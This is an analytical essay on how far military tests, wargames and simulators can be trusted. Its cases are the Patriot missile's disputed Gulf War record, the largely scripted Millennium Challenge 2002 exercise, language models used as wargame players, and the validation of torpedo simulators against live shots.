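The Army said that PAC-2's engineering tests against missiles had been completely successful, both before and during the build-up to the Gulf War. Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reports this claim in the review *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992). The anti-missile programme had also reported a success in September 1986, when a Patriot intercepted a Lance, an American battlefield missile, at 26,000 feet over New Mexico. The Army had three PAC-2 missiles when the build-up began in August 1990 and 480 by January 1991.

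Iraq fired a missile of its own making, the al-Hussein. The Soviet Scud B on which it was based could carry a warhead of about 1,000 kilograms some 300 kilometres. Iraqi engineers cut the warhead to about 300 kilograms and lengthened the fuel tanks, which doubled the range. To a rough approximation, the range of a projectile grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the range takes about 1.4 times the speed. Air resistance also grows with the square of the speed, so at a given height the force on the missile roughly doubles. The lighter warhead and longer tanks also moved the centre of gravity backwards, which made the missile less stable. Sullivan and colleagues give these as likely reasons why the al-Hussein typically broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. (They call it a Scud for short, as nearly everyone did in 1991.)

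A Patriot battery therefore faced a fast warhead followed by a stream of tank fragments and other debris. The physicist Theodore Postol described one result to Congress in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (1992). In a news video from Riyadh, the first of two Patriots exploded hundreds of metres behind a Scud. The Scud then broke up, and a second bright object, probably a piece of tank, appeared 50 to 70 metres from the warhead. The second Patriot seems to have homed on that piece. The warhead flew out of the fireball and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later.

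Speed also caused trouble for the fuse. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) gives a closing speed of 3.0 to 3.5 kilometres a second for the interceptor and the Scud, and a pellet speed of no more than 2.5. Pellets from an explosion behind the warhead could therefore never catch up with it. Postol estimates that a hit was likely within 5 to 10 metres. At 3 kilometres a second, the two missiles close 10 metres in about 3 thousandths of a second, so the fuse had very little time to act.

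During the war, a team of Israeli experts, joined by people from the US Army and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, studied the problem. According to testimony by the Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur, quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the team blamed Patriot's inability to tell a warhead from debris and a fuse that was ineffective at high closing speeds.

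If the test missiles had arrived as fast as an al-Hussein and broken up as it did, a system with those two weaknesses could hardly have passed every test. The tests were probably a fair measure of how Patriot performed against missiles that stayed in one piece, and the Army's mistake was to extrapolate from them. Hildreth cautiously asks whether the Army should have had high confidence in the tests and whether the government had understood the Iraqi threat. A better copy of the interceptor would not have improved the Patriot tests. In the Mark 14 tests, by contrast, the problem was the weapon, and even firing at a real enemy ship would have revealed little as long as the torpedo carried a camera instead of an exploder.

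However, some of Patriot's failures had little to do with the Scuds. Postol also saw interceptors that launched too late, and others that turned and dived into the ground, which he attributed to software errors. More realistic test missiles would not necessarily have exposed these failures.

### What the percentages count

About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries fired at about 44 of them, roughly 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. Each Scud fired at counts as one engagement, however many interceptors the battery launched. The batteries launched 158 interceptors in all, so destroying a single warhead would give a success rate of 2.3 percent per engagement but 0.6 percent per launch. The House Committee on Government Operations reports that at least 45 percent of the interceptors went after debris or false targets.

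The Army also defined success in more than one way. It scored a warhead kill if the Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode, burn up or fail to go off, and a mission kill if the Patriot diverted the Scud enough to prevent significant damage in the defended area.

Outside reviewers soon questioned the Army's scores. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, examined the two main documents behind a claim of about 70 percent success overall. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), its testimony of April that year, concluded that the documents did not support the claim. The Army had meanwhile redone its analysis, which GAO reviewed in September in GAO's second *Operation Desert Storm* report (1992). The main estimates are these:

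| Estimate | Result | Counted out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early official claim, 1991 | 45 of 47 intercepted (96%) | Scuds engaged | Hildreth and Zinsmeister (1991), *The Patriot Air Defense System* |
| Army, December 1991 | Over 80% success in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel | Engaged Scuds within Patriot's coverage zone | Hildreth |
| Army, April 1992 | 70% hit in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Scuds engaged | House Committee on Government Operations |
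| Army, April 1992 | 52% of warheads destroyed, 25% with high confidence | Scuds engaged | House Committee on Government Operations |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence of a kill in about 9%, weaker evidence in 16% | Engagements | GAO |
| Video, April 1992 | Possibly well below 10%, even zero | Scuds engaged, inferred from single intercept attempts | Postol |

The Army's own figures for April 1992 were a 70 percent success rate in 28 engagements, or about 20 successes, and a 40 percent rate in another 16, or about 6. Together these make 26 successes in 44 engagements, or 59 percent, which matches the Army's overall figure. That is higher than the 52 percent for destroyed warheads because the Army also counted a mission kill as a success.

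GAO's 9 percent is the share of Patriot engagements with strong evidence of a warhead kill. The published summary mentions both launches and engagements, but the counts in Sullivan and colleagues show that the denominator is engagements. The Army claimed 11 warhead kills with high confidence, a quarter of the 44 engagements. GAO found strong evidence for about four of them, which is 9 percent of the engagements but less than 3 percent of the 158 launches. Strong evidence included a recovered warhead with holes in it, or radar data that showed debris in the air after the Patriot exploded. For the other seven kills, GAO found weaker evidence, such as radar tracks showing that a Patriot had come close. The true kill rate could therefore have been higher than 9 percent. It could also have been lower, because the House committee had doubts about even the few kills with strong evidence.

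Other reviewers who demanded proof also found few successes. Hildreth found that the Army had credible data at every step of its own method for only one claimed warhead kill. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, which would be about 6 percent of the 16 engagements there.

Hildreth and Zinsmeister report that Raytheon explained the low success rate in Israel by pointing out that the Israeli military recorded a failure whenever a warhead, fuel tank or other debris made a crater or did damage on the ground. The company said that excluding damage from tanks and debris would have raised the rate by another 35 percent. Israel also had only two batteries at first, with partly trained crews who sometimes fired manually. These differences might explain some of the gap between Israel and Saudi Arabia, but they cannot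 explain the gap between the Army's revised 40 percent for Israel and Arens's single interception, unless most of the interceptions the Army counted left the warhead able to explode.

### What news cameras could show

Postol's low estimate came from television footage. In about 14 to 16 engagements, roughly 30 percent of the total, he counted some 25 intercept attempts that clearly missed and one that hit something, perhaps only a piece of tank. To compare this with the Army's claim, he had to convert a success rate per Scud into one per interceptor. If each interceptor hits with probability p, and a battery fires three at each Scud, the chance that at least one hits is

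P = 1 − (1 − p)³.

The Army claimed an intercept rate of P = 0.8 for Saudi Arabia. At that rate, p is about 0.42, so around two in five of the filmed attempts should have been hits. The chance of exactly one hit in 26 attempts is then 26 × p × (1 − p)²⁵, or less than one in 60,000. If P is 0.4, the chance is about one in 17.

By the same formula, if the true intercept rate was 10 percent, p is about 0.035 and the chance of exactly one hit in 26 is 37 percent. The videos are therefore compatible with a 10 percent rate, and Postol's "possibly even zero" is the lower end of a range. He also had to assume that the filmed attempts were a random sample, although clouds blocked the view on many nights. The calculation also assumes that the interceptors hit or miss independently. If two Patriots chase the same piece of debris, their misses are one failure counted twice, and the footage is weaker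 evidence against the Army's claim.

The main objection was that news cameras were too slow to show a hit. They recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud travelled about 70 metres between frames. If a Patriot exploded 5 metres in front of a Scud just after one frame, the next frame would show the Scud 65 metres past the explosion, and a good intercept would look like a late one. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified at the same hearing, argued that videos would nearly always mislead analysts in this way. The Army's White Sands test range reached a similar conclusion in a short study, and the Army and Raytheon held that the outcome of an engagement could not be determined from the footage.

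Lewis and Postol replied that a slow camera can produce only a limited error. Let J be the distance the Scud travels between two frames, and suppose that the fireball first appears a distance of N × J behind it. The Patriot exploded at some moment since the previous frame, so the Scud has moved at most J since then. The true distance at the explosion was therefore at least

(N − 1) × J.

In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, N was about 9. With J at 70 metres, the Patriot missed by at least 560 metres, more than 50 times the distance at which its pellets were likely to hit. Lewis and Postol counted an attempt as a clear miss only if N was at least about 3, and the average was about 10. If the camera pointed almost along the Scud's path, both distances shrank on the screen, but their ratio stayed the same. If the explosion was not on the Scud's path at all, the Patriot had missed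 and no calculation was needed.

Sullivan and colleagues, a panel convened by the American Physical Society, accepted this reasoning and found most of the technical objections weak. They also noted that White Sands had worked almost entirely from edited newscasts, which left out much of the original footage. In the engagements with the best footage, they count 32 intercept attempts on 17 Scuds, and 24 of those attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so distance alone could not show whether the attempt had missed, and Postol and Lewis had to rely on what happened next.

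The video evidence is more open to argument here. Postol and Lewis took a bright flash on the ground to be the explosion of a live warhead. Zimmerman suggested that leftover fuel, or a dud warhead hitting the ground at high speed, could also cause a flash, and he showed test videos in which missiles without explosives produced one. He also doubted that the leading bright object was always the warhead. The panel itself disagreed with Lewis and Postol about why that object glowed, because it calculated that air friction alone could not make it so bright.

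The panel's list of engagements shows how much depends on the flashes. According to the panel's summary, Postol and Lewis scored 29 engagements, with 28 failures, one undecided case and no proven warhead kill. Up to two of the 29 may be duplicates. Another of the 29 was the Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 Americans, at which, according to Hildreth and Zinsmeister, no Patriot was fired. Excluding these three leaves at least 25 failures among 44 engagements. Even if every other engagement succeeded, the success rate would be at most 19 in 44, or 43 percent, well below the Army's 59 percent. This limit holds whether or not the scored engagements were a random sample.

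But the only evidence for nine of the failures is a flash on the ground. If those nine are not counted as failures, the highest possible success rate rises to 28 in 44, or 64 percent, and the Army's figure becomes possible. Patriot would have had to succeed in 26 of the 28 remaining engagements, and the footage shows no certain kill in any engagement it covers. The Army's figure is very unlikely to be right, but that is a weaker conclusion than the "absolute contradiction" the panel saw between the Army's scores and the videos.

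### A war record too poor to check the tests

Measuring how far the tests had misled the Army would require comparing them with a reliable record of the war, but the Army's record had gaps at every stage. Its Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that the recorders would cause malfunctions. Operators could print out tracking data by pressing a button, but they seldom did so under attack, and Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills.

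Patriot's computer recorded a probable kill when an interceptor exploded about where and when it should. But according to Patriot's chief engineer, the system could record a kill even when the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for one. GAO's analysts told the House committee that in some cases operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

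Damage on the ground might have provided a check, as the net did for the torpedo. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, argued that it had. A Scud warhead held 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses. More than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the populated areas without widespread devastation, so he concluded that something must have stopped them. This argument is strongest for cities, where somebody would notice an explosion, but many of the Scuds claimed as kills fell in the desert, the sea or thinly populated country. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds, and witnesses reported warheads filled with concrete.

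One engineer searched for damage in Saudi Arabia for 5 days in February 1991 and 19 days in March, and his report covered about a third of the engagements there. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. The Army nevertheless treated a lack of reported damage as evidence of a kill, so a less thorough search would produce a higher success rate.

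The test firings also influenced the scores. Hildreth identifies the expectation that Patriots would destroy Scuds as a critical assumption in the Army's assessment, and this expectation came from the tests. Where the combat evidence was ambiguous, the Army was partly relying on the estimate from the tests to score the combat results that should have checked that estimate. The umpires of the Fleet Problems had a similar difficulty when they borrowed their rules from the war games. The Army's assessment team was not independent either, since its members came from the Patriot Program Office, related Army offices and Raytheon.

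The video evidence makes it very likely that Patriot did much worse in the war than in its tests. But the more reliable evidence is consistent with a success rate of either zero or 20 percent, and the difference matters to a commander deciding how far to rely on the system. A success rate also does not show how much of the shortfall was due to the Scuds' speed, their break-up or faults in Patriot's software. To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know what the radar detected and where each interceptor was when it exploded.

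General Jay Garner, who represented the Army at the 1992 hearing, said that the Army knew Patriot had succeeded but had no scientific proof, and that it had collected the best data it could in a war. His second point is partly fair, because nobody could have put a test range's high-speed cameras around Riyadh. But many air-defence radars came with built-in recorders as standard. The Israelis attached recorders to a few Patriot units, but they began late in the war and collected little data.

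## Wargames of future forces: Millennium Challenge 2002 and stand-in players

Patriot's testers fired a real interceptor at a stand-in target, but a wargame about a future war uses stand-ins for almost everything. Players replace commanders, software replaces weapons, and an invented country replaces the enemy. The US military held its largest game of this kind, Millennium Challenge 2002, in the summer before it invaded Iraq. A retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet at the start, the controllers restored the ships, and the American side then won. Neither the defeat nor the victory is a usable estimate of how the future force would have fought, although some smaller findings are valid.

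### A war set in 2007

Congress ordered the event, and US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, spent two years preparing it. The event cost $250 million, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015). It mainly tested "rapid decisive operations", the idea of winning in weeks a campaign that would previously have taken months. Staff were to use an "operational net assessment", a body of intelligence on the enemy's forces, politics and economy, to help predict the consequences of each American action. Commanders would then choose military, diplomatic or economic means according to the effects they wanted.

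General Buck Kernan, who led the command, described the exercise's scale at a press briefing, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). About 13,500 people took part, at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations. The command linked 42 simulation programs into one battle. The live forces included ships, paratroopers and marines, and the simulation put its fleet where the real ships were. Because of the war in Afghanistan, the transport aircraft for the main landing were available for only 36 hours.

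The American side, Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, who played a rogue commander in a Gulf state. Kernan announced beforehand that the exercise would be free play and that Red could win.

The two sides did not imagine their future equipment equally freely. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, writes that Red had to justify each capability in detail, while Blue had weapons that were years away. Blue's ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy would have owned even if the first 50, due in 2008, had arrived a year early. He warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence. (The Pentagon released his report in part in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive asked for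 it.)

### The attack on the fleet

Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so he struck first. His forces fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. By Zenko's account, the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. OODA Loop, summarising a trade newsletter, describes a fleet of only 16 ships.

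Kernan still had real troops waiting to carry out a landing, so he told the controllers to refloat the ships. Umpires had done the same for the carriers in the Fleet Problems. According to Van Riper's report, the controllers then counted only four ships as destroyed, far fewer than in the simulation, and none of them was a major warship or an amphibious ship. They based their figures on how many ships Blue needed to continue.

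The larger figure came from a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience, who judged how much damage the simulated hits would have done. He later learned that a fault in the linked simulations had prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles. When he removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the scale of the defeat did not depend on the fault.

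The losses did, however, depend on the fleet's position and its defences. Kernan explained that the real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes close to the coast. The simulation therefore moved the whole fleet to within sight of the shore, whereas the navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon to give its defences more time to work. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they had begun firing at civilian aircraft and shipping. Either problem could have affected nearly every missile in the attack. Neither Kernan nor Van Riper mentions a rerun with the ships further out and their defences on, so nobody can say whether the corrected loss would have been 18 ships or two.

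A reporter at the briefing objected that the navy said it wanted to fight in crowded coastal waters, so testing a fleet close to shore was not that unfair. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a navy that chose to fight there would have its defences switched on.

### How the game reached its ending

From the start, Red could not attack the American forces as they deployed, fire ballistic missiles outside set hours or begin a major offensive at night. After the attack on the fleet, the controllers intervened much more. From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions to Red's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. In messages reproduced in Van Riper's report, the controllers told Red's air defences to turn on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. They would switch off any that survived. Red could not fire on the aircraft bringing in the landing force, and Van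 Riper could not use chemical weapons. When Blue was too weak to take four islands, the controllers arranged a surrender on two of them. They also gave Blue the location of Red's commander, whom Blue's sensors had failed to find, until his planned death on 9 August.

Van Riper gave up command six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser. He concluded that the controllers had settled the result by 31 July at the latest and that the event was credible only as training.

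Kernan replied that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. In a real war, he said, commanders would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed elsewhere, but Kernan could not keep the aircraft past their 36 hours. He also complained that Red knew exactly when Blue would have to act. Van Riper was therefore exploiting limits that existed only in the game, just as Blue benefited from limits on Red. Kernan had a practical reason for many of his restrictions, since without them the troops might have gone home with nothing done. But because Red was not allowed to resist the landing, the landing does not show that Blue could have succeeded against resistance.

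U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which became public only years later, largely agrees with Van Riper about the ending. In passages quoted by Zenko, it says that the controllers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory. Yet its foreword calls the event the most extensive and realistic assessment to date of the command's concepts.

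### Which findings survive

Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming, and this finding does not depend on the simulated battle because the failure happened before the software had calculated any hits. Van Riper writes that Red rehearsed the attack on 26 July with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and that Blue did not react. An intelligence summary had already connected Red's flights over water with training for a simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship. General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, admitted that the net assessment had failed. He added that Bell had sensed the danger, apparently from talking to his commanders over the new information network, but that his staff and their tools had not detected it.

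The failure is weaker evidence of what a finished net assessment could do. Kernan pointed out that people had compiled this one by hand because the software did not exist. In Kass's terms, the capability was not ready, so the experiment could not show whether it would have helped.

The best-supported success involved much more modest equipment. Kernan's staff had spent about $500,000 building a system for planning a battle from an aircraft in flight. Bell used it on a real transport plane to keep in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes, while changing from the aircraft to a ship. Because the device, the users and the distances were all real, the trial showed that the system worked, though not how it would cope with enemy jamming. As in the interwar exercises, the experimenters learned most about communication and procedure.

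Millennium Challenge 2002 does not show that the future force would win quickly, because Red was no longer free to stop it. It also does not show that the future fleet would lose 19 ships. Red's attack suggests only that a large, simultaneous strike might overwhelm a fleet near the shore. The navy could test this with corrected simulations and other players.

### Why one game is one observation

Even with perfect software and no interference, the game would have been a single run of a process that depended on many human choices. With other commanders, Red might have waited or Blue might have kept the carrier outside the Gulf. Because each choice affects the next, even a thousand simulated missile shots in one game provide only one observation of the game's outcome.

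If a fleet like Blue's is crippled in a single game, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of that outcome runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Ten independent games with the same result would raise the lower end to 69 percent. Bradford and Gellert, two retired colonels at the US Army War College, write that an estimate of the future from one run "will be precisely wrong".

An analyst needs results from many Red commanders to estimate Red's overall chance of crippling the fleet, because rerunning one commander's orders only measures how often that plan works. If half of all possible commanders would strike first and succeed 80 percent of the time, and the other half would choose plans that work 10 percent of the time, the overall chance is 45 percent. But an analyst who reruns the simulation a thousand times with one commander's orders will get close to either 80 or 10 percent.

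Repeating a game with the same people does not solve this, because they learn. After the controllers refloated the fleet, Bell's team applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off later ones. This was useful training but not a second independent measurement, particularly because Red had less freedom by then.

Experimental games go further than repetition by deliberately changing one thing. Half of the teams, chosen at random, might play a scenario with a new sensor while the other half play it without. The difference in results estimates what the sensor adds in that game. But to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in Blue's win rate from 50 to 80 percent, at the usual significance level, the experimenters need about 39 teams in each group. That is feasible when a game involves a few officers around a computer, but not when it involves 13,500 people and borrowed aircraft.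 Kernan said he would prefer to test such concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, adjust and start again.

Another option is to combine games that different organisations have already played. Wong, Denny and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Synthesis Framework to Understand Results across Defense Experiments, Studies, and Wargames*, developed a procedure in which analysts record each event's assumptions and conditions before comparing results. They found that fewer than 12 percent of the entries in a US military database of such events came with a report, so anyone who had not attended could learn little from most of them.

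Repeating the game reduces only the sampling error. If the software leaves the ships' defences switched off in all 78 games, the estimate will be precise but still wrong.

### Whom the players stand for

Van Riper was a surrogate for an enemy general, and much of the quarrel was about how well he represented that general. Kernan told him he was playing out of character and the real opponent would never have done what he did. Cash said the command had worked at length on a persona for the rogue commander, and using chemical weapons made no sense for that persona. Van Riper replied that the persona he had received clearly included a willingness to use them if Blue invaded. The general was fictional, so no one could settle the dispute by checking his record.

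Whether the Red commander behaves like a real enemy matters more for some questions than for others. To estimate how often a plan would succeed, experimenters need opponents who act as the likely enemy would, including making the same mistakes. If they want to know whether the plan has a serious weakness, they need the most resourceful opponent they can get, provided he uses only means the enemy could have. An unusually clever Red commander gives a poor estimate of average losses, but he can still show that a particular attack is possible. Kernan had chosen Van Riper for being "devious", a quality useful for finding weaknesses. When the command objected that a real enemy would not act as he did, it was judging him as if the purpose were to estimate average results.

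Blue's players were surrogates too. The headquarters that had prepared for 18 months left for Afghanistan in June, and another took over with less than two weeks' notice. In more recent army games, Bradford and Gellert saw experts struggle as much with the rules as with the new ideas about war. In both cases, poor performance could be due to the players' unfamiliarity with the game rather than weaknesses in the future force.

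### A game about an unmanned wingman

A smaller study was much clearer about what could be learned from its players. The US Army was considering Wingman, a semi-autonomous armed vehicle that would accompany soldiers. In *Early Synthetic Prototyping*, Murray, Darken and colleagues (2014) put a virtual version into a military computer game to find out whether players would give feedback that developers could use, and whether the developers would value it.

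The players were 24 officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, in six groups of four, the first of which was a pilot. Some had no ground combat experience, and eight never played computer games. In sessions of two to three hours, each group used the vehicles to follow a convoy at night without being noticed, to attack a guarded prison and to defend a position for five minutes. In the last two scenarios, two of the four played the enemy. The researchers recorded what the players said and interviewed them afterwards.

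The players had many ideas the researchers had not built into the scenarios. More than half suggested using the vehicle as a decoy, and some wanted to remove its gun and use it as a moving shield. Many found it hard to steer the vehicle and aim the turret separately, so they asked for automatic driving between set points or a second operator. On the convoy mission they wanted speed during the chase and armour for the fight at the end, which suggested that the vehicles in a team should not all be alike.

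In the game's convoy scenario, 75 percent of group runs failed to stay undetected. This figure does not measure how often an enemy would notice a real Wingman, because the players used a keyboard and mouse, ten of them reported losing their bearings, and the software determined how far the engine noise carried. The software also treated a small bush as a solid obstacle, although the real vehicle would have rolled over it.

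Murray and colleagues judged the method valid for refining early requirements and for rough comparisons between designs, and they sensibly left detailed performance to other tools. Their evidence that the feedback was valuable is weaker, since it rests mainly on their own assessment and on the enthusiasm of the players, 23 of whom said they would play again. They did not compare the players' suggestions with what soldiers asked for after using a real vehicle. But a suggestion needs less support than a measurement, because engineers can still reject it before building anything.

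### Language models as players

Expert players are expensive and hard to assemble, but a language model, an AI model that reads and writes text, can play the same crisis a thousand times overnight. A model that replaces an expert stands in for someone who is already standing in for a real decision-maker, so the estimate depends on how closely the model plays like the expert and how closely the expert plays like the decision-maker.

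*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) tested whether language models behave like the human players they would replace. In the study, 214 national security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same teams. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but individual actions and strategic tendencies differed significantly, and the models could be more aggressive. The simulated choices also depended on which model was used, and on whether it chose directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. Those discussions were shallow and unnaturally harmonious. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, although one would expect it to matter a great deal among people.

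Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so its results are out of date. But experimenters still have to compare models with people, for each new model and kind of crisis. The insensitivity to personality is a particular problem when a game is played repeatedly, because the repetitions are supposed to capture the variety among commanders.

### Insight, prediction and purchases

Many defenders of wargames would say that this asks too much of the games, which are meant for insight and not prediction. Kernan said after the event that it had not been about winning or losing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, took a similar view in its *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003). It argued that people are so central to military operations that experimenters cannot control the variables as a physicist would, and that an experiment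 "fails only if nothing is learned", even if the concept being tested turns out badly.

A single game can be enough to generate ideas and expose weaknesses. Bell learned from his defeat and later set up at least 20 teams to challenge his own plans. But officers can also learn something false and harmful from a game, such as that an enemy will leave his radars on.

The defence fails altogether when a sponsor uses the outcome to justify a purchase, because a buyer needs to know how well the system will perform. Joint Forces Command had already done something similar with a game the year before. Zenko reports that the controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them, and the command then told Congress that the game had corroborated its concepts.

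The services again had reason to care about the result in 2002. Cash said they listened carefully once political leaders suggested it might affect budgets. The command showed some restraint by submitting only two of its four main concepts to the military's requirements council and holding back effects-based operations and the net assessment as unready. But an air force general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* credited the stealth of the B-2 bomber and the F/A-22 fighter, which was not yet in service, with breaking through the enemy's air defences. In the same event, the controllers were ordering those defences to show themselves and absorb the strikes. An official who cited that success as evidence for buying the fighter would need to show that the aircraft would also have got through if the Red commander had been free to keep his radars off.

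## Simulators and stand-in aircraft in current weapons testing

Weapon testers can get hundreds of results by connecting part of a real weapon to a computer that imitates its surroundings, whereas a wargame as large as Millennium Challenge gives only one. The US Navy does this with torpedoes and also fires the same torpedoes at sea, which gives it calibration pairs for checking the simulator. Aircraft developers similarly run software in a simulator, then on an existing aircraft, and later on the new aircraft they are building.

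### A real torpedo in a simulated ocean

The Navy's Weapons Analysis Facility in Newport, Rhode Island, runs a torpedo's real guidance and control section against a simulated ocean. A computer generates the sounds that would reach the torpedo from the water and from a target submarine, and the torpedo's electronics respond to them. Engineers call this a hardware-in-the-loop simulation. The Navy uses it because shots at sea are costly and a torpedo's performance depends on many features of the ocean and the engagement, according to *The Importance of M&S [modelling and simulation] in Operational Testing* (McGinnity, 2016).

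McGinnity, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit adviser to the US government, describes a modest use of the facility in planning sea trials. Testers vary dozens of factors in the simulator to find which matter most, then design the trials around those. If simulated results change sharply with water depth, the Navy knows to fire at several depths, even if the simulated hit rates are wrong. This helps because computers cannot reproduce the full ocean, which limits the accuracy of the facility's predictions.

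Comparing two torpedoes in a simulator requires more accuracy. In 2004 the Navy was preparing new electronics for its heavy torpedo, the Mk 48, that were meant to perform just like the old ones. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic weapons testing for the Pentagon, supported a plan to run the old and new guidance sections side by side in the simulator and add a few shots at sea. A simulated ocean that is too quiet makes the task easier for both torpedoes, so much of the error cancels out. But it cancels only if both would have reacted to the missing noise in the same way, which is less certain when one has a new sonar. DOT&E reported that, for a later version with a new sonar, the Navy accredited, or officially approved, the simulator for side-by-side comparisons in deep water.

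The new electronics completed their comparison in the simulator, but in end-to-end tests at sea the Navy found an electrical fault that shorted the torpedo's program memory, according to DOT&E. The simulator contained real guidance electronics, but not a whole torpedo running through the water. In *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a National Research Council panel argues that such surprises are almost unavoidable. Engineers build a simulation from what they know about components and earlier systems, so it often lacks the failures that nobody has thought of. US law bars the Pentagon from basing an operational evaluation of a major weapon on simulation alone, and the panel strongly endorsed that rule.

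### Comparing the simulator with the sea

An average can hide large errors. McGinnity gives an example that compares a simulator with live shots in four test conditions. One produces 15, 12, 6 and 9, and the other produces 9, 15, 12 and 6. The average difference is zero, yet the two disagree in every condition. McGinnity therefore prefers methods that show where the simulator agrees with live results.

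Often there is only one live shot in each condition. For a measure such as miss distance, testers can run the simulator many times in that condition and see how unusual the live shot would be among the simulated ones. Let p be the probability of a result at least as extreme as the live one if the simulator is right. A test devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher combines these probabilities over N conditions:

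X = −2 Σ ln p.

If the simulator is right, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. If the four values of p are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, X is 7.0, and a correct simulator would produce a value at least that high 54 percent of the time. If the last live shot instead had a p of 0.001, X would rise to 19.4 and the probability would fall to about 1 percent. A bad result in one condition can therefore make the whole simulator fail the test, and the testers still have to find out what went wrong in that condition.

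Another method pools live and simulated runs in one equation. If R is the range at which the torpedo detects its target, D is the water depth, and L is 1 for a live run and 0 for a simulated one, the testers fit

R = b₀ + b₁L + b₂D + b₃(L × D) + error.

If b₃ is zero, b₁ is a constant gap between results at sea and results in the simulator. Otherwise the gap changes with depth, and the simulator may be accurate in deep water but inaccurate in shallow water.

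All these tests treat the simulator as right unless the data show otherwise, so a wrong simulator can easily pass when there are few live shots. In *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*, Miller (2023), also at IDA, fits one equation for the probability of a hit to the live runs and another to the simulated runs, then tests whether their coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. To see how often this works, Miller built a small difference into invented data. With 60 live and 90 simulated runs, the test detected the difference only 10 to 12 percent of the time, and a variant detected it 43 percent of the time. With 400 live and 600 simulated runs, both detected it at least 98 percent of the time.

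Finding no significant difference may therefore be only weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Suppose a simulator gives a hit rate of 70 percent, and 42 of 60 live shots hit, which is also 70 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the hit rate at sea still runs from about 58 to 82 percent. Testers should report how large a simulator error their live shots could have failed to detect, because a difference of 12 percentage points may matter a great deal to a commander.

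The validity of a simulation check also depends on which results testers compare with the predictions. The National Research Council's panel examined a simulation of which parts of a tank an American anti-tank weapon would damage. Air Force testers checked whether the parts that the weapon damaged had a high predicted chance of damage. They didn't check whether the undamaged parts had a low one, so a simulation that predicted damage to every part would have scored well.

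### Conditions without live shots

Between 2018 and 2021 the Navy tested new Mk 48 software called APB 5. The 2021 edition of DOT&E's annual entry on the weapon, *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications*, reported 193 firings at sea, 66 more than planned. That year the Navy also ran 216 engagements in the Environment Centric Weapons Analysis Facility, a successor to the original simulator. However, it had fired too few torpedoes in certain conditions, partly because submarines were not available in the right waters. The extra firings reduced the sampling error, but mostly not in those conditions.

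In 2022 DOT&E concluded that APB 5 was effective overall, but it could not assess the torpedo against submarines using certain countermeasures, such as decoys, or against submarines in acoustically difficult waters. A simulator would be especially useful for these conditions, but they are also hard to simulate. Two years later, DOT&E still wanted live data from the missing environments, and the Navy had not finished the simulator's models of surface ships and of reverberation, the echoes that sonar receives from the sea itself.

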